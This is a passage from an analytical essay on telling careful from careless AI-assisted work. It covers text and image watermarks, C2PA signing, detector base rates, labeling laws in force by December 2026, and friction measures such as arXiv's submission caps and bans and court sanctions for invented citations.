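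Provenance measures, which show where an item came from, help recipients judge quality only if AI involvement is a sign that the sender skipped checks. That was the case on Stack Overflow in 2022, when so many AI-written answers were wrong that the site banned them all. But curl's AI-disclosure form stopped being useful once good reports involved AI as well as bad ones.

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains how a watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation. Here is a made-up continuation of Anthropic's example:

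| Text so far | Equally good next words | Word the key selects |
|---|---|---|
| The weather today was cold and | overcast, grey | grey |
| … grey, so we stayed | inside, indoors | indoors |
| … indoors and played | cards, chess | cards |

Suppose a text contains 20 such choices, each between two words. In a watermarked text, all 20 match the key. In any other text, about 10 match by luck, and all 20 would match only about once in a million texts. If someone edits the watermarked text until only 15 match, the evidence is much weaker, because about 2% of unmarked texts would have at least 15 matches. In a longer text, the same proportion of matches is stronger evidence. With 100 choices, the probability of at least 75 matches by luck is about one in 3.5 million.

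Detection is harder in practice because a detector has no record of which words had plausible alternatives. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark's key can't influence the next word. Watermarks are therefore weak in short or factual passages and in most code.

In tests on longer prose, watermarks often remained detectable after editing. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, a 2026 paper on estimating how much of a collection is AI-made, reports that detectors caught 88% to 98% of watermarked documents after edits that left roughly 30% of the watermark. For four of the five schemes compared in *ByteMark* (2026), including Google's SynthID, a randomly chosen watermarked text scored higher than a randomly chosen human one more than 95% of the time, even after random changes to 15% of the words or tokens. That doesn't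 guarantee a high detection rate in practice, because a threshold set on unedited text may be too strict for edited text.

Some watermarks remain detectable after more editing than others. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculate how much of a watermark must survive for a detector to find it. They write the surviving fraction as *n*^(−*p*), where *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and the uncertainty of each token as *n*^(−*q*), so a larger *q* means more predictable text. In very long texts, a detector can find OpenAI's textGrain watermark only if *p* + *q* is below ½, but it can find two older types if 2*p* + *q* is below 1. For 10,000 tokens and *q* = ¼, these limits correspond to surviving fractions of about 10% for textGrain and 3% for the older types. These percentages are only a rough guide because the theory ignores constant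 factors.

A careful user is likely to write her own text and then have a model improve it. Few published error rates cover such mixed text, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own press release, uses Claude only to tidy or translate it, and ends up with an AI signature on it.

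That is the main drawback for honest users, because the watermark seems to do little harm to the writing. Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind test on live Gemini traffic in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Code needs more care, as *Watermarks Without Verification* describes a study in which programs worked less often when a watermark influenced every token. That loss mostly disappeared when the watermark influenced only tokens where the model had a real choice.

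A text watermark requires the developer to add the mark and then let others check for it. So far, most recipients can't check for one. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, along with some business customers. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* it calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

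Each developer also has its own key, so an editor who wants to know whether any AI wrote a manuscript has to run several detectors. If she used ten and each wrongly flagged 1% of human text, together they would flag almost 10% of it. Watermark detectors can avoid this with a much stricter threshold for flagging text, but they then miss more AI text that is short or edited.

### Watermarks in images and signed metadata

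An image has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does. The developer's software makes changes across the pixels that are too small to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Google has spread its watermarking system, SynthID, well beyond its own products. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

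Signed metadata attaches a record to the file without changing the picture. Under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, the software notes how it made or changed the image, calculates a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A viewer's software can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which will differ if someone has altered the image without adding to the record.

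A signature prevents people from forging a record, but the record can still be lost. Metadata can disappear when a website or program processes a file, so OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in its images. The metadata can hold more information and the watermark is more likely to stay with the picture, but either can still be lost or removed.

Platforms also have to show the mark to users, and in 2025 they usually didn't. That October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. That same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labeled only about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. Both tests are more than a year old and came before most of the laws described below, so platforms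 may do better now.

### Detectors and base rates

A detector such as Pangram's works without anyone's cooperation. Its developer trains a classifier on many examples of human and AI text, and the classifier learns which patterns of wording and structure distinguish them. It then scores each new text, and the operator sets the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

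The best detectors have become very accurate on some material. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), tested several detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. Pangram's detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. But as mentioned earlier, the same company's detector did not flag about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-made. Some of those articles may have been copied from human writers. Jabarian and Imas's test avoids this problem because the source of each passage was known.

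Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations if AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, and an editor runs it on 10,000 items:

| Share of items made by AI | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |

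The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last one, human items outnumber AI items by 99 to 1, so a 1% error rate produces slightly more false flags than true ones. Graphite, which used Surfer's AI detector to study web articles, found that it wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI articles. At those rates, only 72% of flags would be right if 10% of items were AI-made.

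A detector can be right that a text is AI-written even when its author checked it carefully. If authors had properly checked 600 of the 1,000 AI items in the middle row, a detector that catches checked and unchecked items equally well would flag 540 checked AI items, 360 unchecked ones and 90 human ones. So 91% of the flags would correctly identify AI text, but only 36% would identify unchecked AI text. An editor who rejected everything flagged would turn away 540 checked AI items to stop 360 unchecked ones, and would still publish any careless human work that wasn't flagged.

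False flags can also accumulate against one person. If a detector has a 1% error rate and its errors are independent, a student who submits 20 essays written without AI has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. The errors may not be independent, since one person's style could trigger the detector repeatedly. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are out of date, but any new one needs testing on such writers, who also have some of the best reasons to use AI to polish their English.

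Detectors are safer for estimating the amount of AI text in a large collection, because researchers can correct the total for known error rates, as Visokay and colleagues did for the web. Detectors can also help an editor decide what to read first. A false flag then wastes some of the editor's time instead of keeping an honest author from being published.

### Why marks mostly catch cooperative users

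Many careless users will leave a watermark in place because they have nothing to hide or don't know it is there, and careful users will often do the same. Deceptive users have a reason to choose tools that don't mark their output, so watermarks are least likely to appear on output meant to mislead people.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the software that turns its predictions into text, so the model's developer can't guarantee that the text has a watermark. They don't have to give up much quality to do this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

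Being three months behind the newest model probably matters less to a propagandist than to a programmer, who may need that model to solve a hard problem. Even GPT-3, now very old, could write usable propaganda. But choosing, installing and running a model takes some skill and money, so a watermark could still catch casual deceivers, such as a student or small-time spammer who uses whichever chatbot is handy.

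Closed models don't mark everything either. Anthropic watermarks text from its supported models worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the mark to one region. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported in October that OpenAI would start more narrowly, with eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Business customers who build on its models elsewhere can opt in, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

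If recipients come to expect a mark on everything AI-made, watermarks on other people's work could help a deceptive user pass off unmarked AI output as human. Anthropic warns that the absence of a mark proves nothing, but a reader who sees a label on one post and none on the next has no reason to know that.

### What labels do to readers

Experiments show that labels can make people doubt an item, though they don't reliably make it less persuasive. Altay and Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, 2024). Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The label reduced trust in both true and false headlines, even when a human had written them. Its effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

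An honest publisher that discloses its use of AI therefore loses some of its readers' trust, while a false headline loses only part of its appeal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, relays a similar claim from the Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If the loss is large, even careful publishers have a reason to hide their use of AI.

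*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The researchers told some that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on their willingness to share it.

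The two results may differ because readers can judge a headline by little except its source, whereas they can judge an argument by its reasons, which may seem just as good coming from a machine. If so, labels would be least effective against the long, fact-filled conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues found to be so persuasive.

Labeling some false content may also make people more willing to share false content that has no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none were labeled. When the researchers labeled some of the false headlines as false, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unlabeled false ones, presumably because some people assumed the unlabeled headlines had been checked.

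On those figures, labeling reduces the total sharing of false headlines only if it covers more than about 32% of them (0.32 × 16.1 + 0.68 × 36.2 ≈ 29.8). The 30% labeling rate that Indicator measured for AI content would fall just short. The comparison is rough, because an AI label has a weaker effect than a "false" label, and unlabeled items might gain less credibility when labels are rare. Still, it suggests that labeling a small share of fakes could lead to more sharing of them than labeling none.

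A label has more effect when a company acts on it, as Deezer does when it leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. A search engine could likewise leave marked pages out of its results, which would cut a content farm's income even if readers never noticed the label. But this would also hide the doctor's article unless the search engine had another way to distinguish it from the content farm's pages.

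### Labeling laws in December 2026

Laws in the EU, California and China now require some AI developers to mark their output:

| Law | In force since | Developers must | Publishers or platforms must |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Mark AI text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Mark AI images, audio and video, and offer a free detection tool | Show users provenance data, from January 1, 2027 |
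| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, including to text | Look for metadata and other signs of AI, and label what they find |

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), developers had until December 2, 2026, to make systems already on the market before August 2 comply with the marking rule. That deadline passed three days before this writing, so it is too early to know how well the rule works. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

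On June 10, the European Commission published a voluntary code that sets out how companies can meet these obligations. By November 18, the Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which make leading Chinese models, were not on the list. The law still applies to them in the EU, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that their measures are adequate.

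The code treats very short texts differently. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in such texts, and that the drafters had set the threshold at 200 tokens, about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, including the kind that Russian troll farms paid people to write, so text watermarks can do little against one of the cheapest forms of propaganda.

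Of the rules discussed here, the EU's labeling rule comes closest to separating careful users from careless ones, because it takes account of whether a person has checked the text. According to the European Commission, publishers must label AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that carefully edits an AI-assisted article can publish it without a visible label, though the developer's hidden watermark may remain.

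Its weakness is that outsiders can't easily see whether the review happened. Signatories promise to have policies for human review or editorial control and to make a person or organization responsible, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. But CNET said its editors had rigorously fact-checked its AI articles, and some still contained errors. An editor who approves a draft after a glance may technically comply with the rule. Naming a responsible publisher at least lets regulators and readers know whom to hold accountable.

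California's law does not cover text, so AI-written articles, papers and reviews are exempt. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, according to the California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that the amendment moved the starting date from January to August 2026. From January 2027, large platforms will have to tell users about the provenance data in what they view and may not knowingly remove it, which addresses the failure The Washington Post found.

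China's rules put more of the work on platforms. Users have to declare AI content they post, and platforms have to check each file's metadata and label the content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such. If the metadata is missing, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it, or as suspected when the platform itself detects signs of AI. A developer can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility, but has to keep a record for at least six months. Using declarations and detectors as well as metadata may catch more unmarked content, but it also exposes ordinary users to detectors' false flags.

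### Authenticating trusted sources

Institutions could sign what they vouch for, rather than trying to mark all AI output. A hospital could sign the doctor's article after she has checked it, and readers could confirm the signature in their browsers with almost no effort. The content-farm owner could copy the text, but he couldn't sign a changed version as the hospital, whichever model he used and whether or not it added a watermark.

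Signing also has better incentives, because it depends on people who want others to recognize their work, while marking AI output depends on cooperation from people who may lose by it. Each signature is informative on its own, so the system becomes useful before every honest source signs. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, unmarked false headlines no longer gained credibility when the researchers also marked true headlines as true.

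In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that courts, banks and newsrooms need better detectors less than they need a reliable record of where real evidence came from and who has handled it. Ferrara calls the lack of such a record a provenance gap, and detecting some fakes doesn't close it. Without the record, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. A detector's estimate that the recording is 95% likely to be real may not settle the argument, but a signature from the camera and a record of every later change might.

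Ferrara also describes a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which an employee authorized large transfers after a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues, whose faces and voices were fake. A detector would have had to recognize the fakes during the call. Confirming the request through a separate, trusted channel would have taken a few minutes and worked however convincing the video was.

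Cameras can sign photographs under the C2PA standard as they take them, and from 2028 California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer an option to include such data. The signature shows that a particular device captured the image, but the scene may have been staged, or someone may later add a false caption. A signature on an article likewise identifies the publisher without proving that anyone there checked it. Its value depends on what readers already know about the publisher and what the publisher would lose by being wrong.

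Honest people without an established name gain less from signing their work. A freelance journalist, a new researcher or a witness with an old phone may have no way to sign material, or may have a signature that nobody recognizes, and a whistleblower may need to stay anonymous. If recipients start to ignore unsigned material, these people will face the same problem as new workers on Freelancer.com, who have no past jobs to show.

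Content farms can also acquire trusted names, as AutoBait did with old web addresses and Brown Brothers Media did with established publications. A signature tied to such an address or title could still be valid under the new owner. Readers would need to learn that the owner had changed, and a browser could show this only if someone kept a public record of who controls each name.

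## Can fees, limits and penalties change the balance?

Friction measures make it harder or more expensive to submit an item or to profit from it. Examples include fees, submission limits, identity checks, fines and lost advertising income. They shift the balance toward careful users only if they burden people who skip checks more than people who check.

### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

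Suppose a recipient audits some of the items that arrive and fines the sender of any that turn out to be wrong. A sender who checks first pays for the checking but can expect fewer fines. Checking saves money when:

chance of audit × reduction in error rate × penalty > cost of checking

If $25 worth of checking cuts the sender's error rate from 20% to 1%, and the recipient audits 10% of items, an unchecked item leads to a fine 2% of the time and a checked one 0.1% of the time. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, so checking saves the sender money only if the fine exceeds $25/0.019, or about $1,316. With a fine of $5,000, a careless sender would lose an average of $100 per item, while a careful one would lose $30, including the $25 for checking.

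More audits can make up for a smaller fine. If software audited every item, a fine of about $132 would be enough. But if the audits missed half the errors, the fine would have to double.

The fine has to rise as models improve. Suppose only 2% of unchecked drafts contain an error and the same $25 of checking cuts this to 1%. The fine must now exceed $25,000, because most people who skip the check have made no mistake. Skipping the check also does less harm when errors are rare, so recipients have less reason to insist on checking.

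This condition applies to careless users, who would rather be right. A deceptive user compares the expected fine with what the item earns him. In the earlier example, a paper mill earned $5,000 per paper. If journals audited 10% of papers, then to deter the mill they would have to fine it more than $50,000 for each fake they caught, and find out who ran it. People banned from the curl project could open new accounts.

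### What a flat fee stops

A flat fee doesn't reward checking, since everyone pays the same whether or not they check. It can still change who sends things, because some senders earn far less per item than others. A content-farm page with 50 views earns at most a dollar, so a one-dollar fee per page would leave no profit. The same fee would add only 1% to the $100 of time the doctor spent checking her article.

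A $50 submission fee wouldn't deter a paper mill that earns $5,000 from a paper. The fee is 1% of that income, and ten submissions would cost only 10%. Many open-access journals already charge authors well over $1,000 to publish, and mills still get papers into them. An honest author without a grant may have to pay the fee herself, so a fee high enough to deter the mill would deter her first.

Refunding the fee for good submissions makes it work like a penalty. Suppose curl had required a $20 deposit with each security report and kept it if the report was wrong. At the old reward of about $1,100, someone submitting guesses with a 1% chance of being right would earn an average of $11 per report but lose $19.80 in deposits. An expert who was right 80% of the time would earn an average of $880 and lose $4. The team would not need extra audits, because it already had to examine every report.

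Organizers can also exempt people from fees if they submit only one item. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it if none of the authors appeared on another submission.

### Email spam: postage and payments

Computer scientists had a similar debate about email. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message, an approach later known as proof of work. Someone who sends ten emails a day would not notice a few seconds of computing per message, but a spammer who sends millions would need many more computers.

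Even a tiny charge per email would have ruined many spammers if they had paid it. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email.

But spammers did not pay for their computing, as Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton pointed out in their 2004 paper *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. Spammers could solve the puzzles on hijacked computers, so the puzzles would have to be hard enough to limit how much mail each hijacked computer could send. Using records from a large internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that puzzles this hard would also stop a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual mail.

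If a computer must spend five minutes solving a puzzle for each email, it can send only 288 a day. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers can still send 2.9 million a day. A charity that sends a newsletter to 5,000 members from one computer needs more than 17 days. In 2006, Debin Liu and Jean Camp suggested giving senders with a good reputation easier puzzles, which would help the charity but not a new sender.

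Levchenko and colleagues (2011) later studied how spammers got paid. They followed the links in spam, bought some of the advertised drugs, software and replica goods, and traced the card payments. They found that a few banks handled the payments for 95% of these goods. A spammer could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank to process card payments was much slower and more expensive.

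Brand owners used this weakness by making test purchases to identify a seller's bank, then complaining to the card network, which pressed the bank to close the account. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that this seriously disrupted sellers when brand owners persisted. One person in the business complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some sellers lasted longer by rejecting orders that looked like test purchases.

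Cutting off payments worked better than postage because it cost honest emailers nothing. AI content farms may have a similar weakness, since many depend on a few advertising services. For example, closing the AdSense account that He and Govindan traced to 18 sites could have cut off advertising income from all of them. But the evidence is thinner for AI spam than for pharmacies. Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing after Google appeared to take away its readers, not its advertisers. Better models were probably the main reason that the reports curl received improved after it stopped paying rewards.

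Paper mills depend on employers who reward publications. In 2020, China's government told institutions to stop paying researchers cash bonuses for papers. The share of cancer papers worldwide that resembled mill products still rose until 2022, perhaps because many customers want a job or promotion rather than a bonus. States that pay for propaganda don't need it to make money, and scammers can avoid card networks by asking for cryptocurrency.

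### arXiv's rules

arXiv has tried several kinds of friction in the past year. Its rule that review articles in computer science must first pass peer review also covers position papers, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's announcement of the change.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (Antoniak, 2026) tested the reasoning behind this rule by running two AI detectors on arXiv papers. AI-written text was more common in review papers than in others, as arXiv had assumed. But other papers are so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-written papers, so a rule aimed at reviews misses about six in seven AI-written papers. The rule could also halve the number of papers in Computers and Society. It applies whether or not an author checked the text, so careful authors of reviews also have to wait for peer review.

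Since January 21, 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, an email address at a reputable institution was enough (Jones, 2026). The rule was meant to reduce fraudulent submissions, but monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March and reached 40,363 in September, twice as many as two years earlier. Some of those may be good papers, and the number might have been higher without the rule. But the rule can't do much about authors who already have access, and *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes a sharp increase in submissions per author.

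### The one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. The evidence can be an invented reference, a leftover chatbot comment, or a table with an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A moderator documents the problem, a section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web.

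This rule passes the test better than the others, because careful authors can use AI freely and have little to fear from the rule. But it is hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson points out that thousands of manuscripts with invented references probably reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to change.

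The effect of a penalty depends heavily on how often it is enforced. Suppose looking up a paper's references takes $50 worth of an author's time and removes a 20% chance of including an invented one. If arXiv bans half of the offenders it could ban, checking is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than $500 to avoid a ban. If it bans 1% of them, that threshold rises to $25,000. A machine learning researcher might give up $500 to avoid a ban, but few would give up $25,000.

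Software can reduce the work moderators do to find suspect submissions. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers. But he said new tools don't stay useful for long, because models change and users react to arXiv's measures. This is especially true of tools that look for invented references, which the best models now rarely produce.

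Another research integrity specialist, Anna Abalkina, thinks the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills rather than legitimate authors. But the ban seems more likely to catch careless authors, who probably produce most invented references. A mill's customer who wants a journal publication may not mind losing access to arXiv. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, so the ban can also fall on someone who trusted a colleague to check the references. This gives co-authors a reason to check each other's work.

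### Limits on submissions

On October 1, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up so much of the volunteer moderators' time that good papers could wait for days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026, 404 Media). September's submissions had also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers.

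Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month. That was 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. One month is too short to judge the policy. The total is also a poor measure of it, because about 21,000 people could have submitted that many papers at two each without breaking the rule. The limit may still have reduced the work that a few very prolific authors created.

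People can also get around it, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all the authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, therefore expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. A paper mill's customers could also each submit their own paper.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. A researcher who uses AI agents and an automated laboratory might go from a question to a result in days, and even rejected papers count toward the limit of two a month. This is a real drawback, but it probably affects few people so far, since most careful researchers don't finish 24 papers a year. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it works out better rules and tools.

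Research funders have the same problem. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept no more than six grant applications per lead researcher each year, after one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap limits the damage one person can do, but reviewers still have to find out which of the six applications are sound. It may also encourage care, because researchers have a reason to send only their six best applications.

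### Have court sanctions worked?

Courts are a good place to test penalties, because the other side's lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases that a brief cites. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would deter other lawyers from doing the same.

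It didn't. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a list of court decisions that involve material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It had 149 cases on June 9, 2025, and 690 on December 16, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Later totals come from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), which gives 1,545 for June 4, 2026, and from the legal software company Vaquill, which gives 2,184 for October 10. The differences between these totals give a rough weekly rate:

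| Period | Cases added | Cases per week |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to December 16, 2025 | 541 | 20 |
| December 16, 2025, to June 4, 2026 | 855 | 35 |
| June 4 to October 10, 2026 | 639 | 35 |

The number of new cases stopped growing in 2026 but has not fallen. Charlotin may add older cases late, and decisions often come months after the filings, so lawyers may already be more careful than the table suggests. More lawyers also use AI now, so a steady number of cases would mean a falling error rate. Either sanctions or better models could explain that fall.

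Penalties vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over a brief. The judge did not fine a third lawyer, who also violated the rules but had received the filing at the last minute. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator, which an expert told the publication was the highest such figure in Canada.

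A modest penalty should often be enough to make checking worthwhile. If looking up a brief's citations takes $100 worth of a lawyer's time, one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and half of these are noticed, checking saves money on average when the penalty exceeds $2,000. But a lawyer who thinks the error rate is only 1% will expect checking to save money only when the penalty exceeds $20,000. Raising fines therefore won't help much if lawyers don't know how often their tools are wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that even AI legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new state court rule that at least reminds lawyers to check, since filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

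Some sanctions also repay the people who did the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. He had first given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money. An order like this shifts the cost of checking to the person who skipped it, which a fine paid to the state does not do.

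### Monitoring by model providers

A company that runs a model can watch for propaganda and block the accounts that produce it. Musser calculated that each block would cost an influence operation about $7 of a worker's time on average, assuming the worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around it.

Monitoring costs the operation very little if the company detects fewer than one in 1,000 outputs, but if it detects one in ten, the operation is better off paying people to write the posts. Over a campaign of ten million posts, perfect monitoring could cost the operation between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million, depending on how many of the model's outputs were usable.

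This works only if the operation has no other model to use. Suppose the company's model produces usable posts 90% of the time, and an unmonitored open-weight model does so 81% of the time. At the earlier price of 8 cents to generate and review an output, the better model is worth only about 0.9 cents more per output, so the operation should switch once monitoring costs it more than that. If each block costs the operation $7, this happens when the company detects about one output in 800. In Musser's simulation, the figure is similar, about one in 500, and the added cost is less than $250,000 for the whole campaign, or less than 2.5 cents per post.

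Musser wrote this in 2023, and open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. For short posts, the two may produce nearly the same share of usable text, and monitoring closed models would then add almost nothing to an operation's costs. Monitoring can also expose an operation to the public, as OpenAI's reports have done, and this calculation leaves out that benefit.

### Newcomers, poorer applicants and anonymous speakers

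Barriers such as fees are often hardest on people with no money or reputation, whether or not they check their work. A $100 submission fee is a small expense for a well-funded laboratory but may be more than a week's income for a student in a poor country. A conference could waive the fee for students in poor countries, but that would give paper mills a reason to recruit authors there.

Endorsement makes access depend on whom someone knows. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they asked arXiv for a disability accommodation and were told it could not make exceptions. This is one person's account, but an unaffiliated author has to persuade a stranger to read the paper or vouch for it unread. A paper mill may find this easier, since it could pay an established author to endorse its papers.

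Penalties are fairer because they depend on behavior, but they can also hurt some people more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams. A one-year arXiv ban could badly hurt a doctoral student looking for a job, while a senior professor would lose much less. Giving a warning for a first offense would reduce this harm, but it would also let every careless author go unpunished once.

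Identity checks may put whistleblowers and dissidents in danger if anyone learns their names, and a state that runs an influence operation can pass the checks by hiring people with genuine identity documents. When recipients can judge what someone submits, a track record under a pseudonym works better than an identity check. A security researcher can earn curl's trust with accurate reports without giving a real name, but this doesn't help a witness who has only one thing to report.

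### Making items cheaper to check

Institutions can make items easier to check instead of adding friction to sending them. In the formula for the cost of an accepted item, (*g* + *v*)/*p*, friction mostly raises *g*, which applies to everyone, whereas easier checking lowers *v*, which applies only to people who check.

Automatic reference checks are the simplest example, and they work for court filings as well as papers. Charlotin offers a tool that checks three legal documents a month for free. Careful authors can check their references before submitting, and editors can check every submission. When every submission is checked, even a mild penalty, such as returning the manuscript uncorrected, may be enough. But these tools catch only citations to works that don't exist, which a careful paper mill or a good model won't include.

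Sharing data lets recipients check more than the references. The anesthetist John Carlisle examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had each patient's records, but in only 2% of those for which he had a summary. Part of the gap arose because the journal requested records when it was suspicious, but some signs of fabrication, such as repeated blocks of numbers, are visible only in the full data. Shared code lets a reviewer rerun an analysis instead of trusting the description. Sharing data or code doesn't prove that the data are real, and open health databases have also supplied raw material for formulaic papers.

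Ma's "blueprints" would make a paper's argument easier to check. Ma argues that authors start with a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, then leave out some of the links when they turn it into prose. Every reviewer has to rebuild the network before judging whether the evidence supports the claims. A blueprint would record the network alongside the paper. Each entry would be a claim, a piece of evidence, an assumption or a definition, and each link would show that one entry supports, expands or contradicts another.

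The article on the blood thinner cited a trial to show that a dose was safe for people with kidney disease. Its blueprint would link that claim to the trial and to the assumption that the trial's patients were similar to people with the disease. A reviewer could check the trial's list of excluded patients and see that this assumption is false, without reading the rest of the article.

The idea comes from mathematics, where large Lean projects divide a proof into small steps that different people can work on. Outside mathematics, no program can confirm that a link holds, so people or AI reviewers would still have to judge each one. Ma has built a prototype and acknowledges that making a blueprint takes expert judgment.

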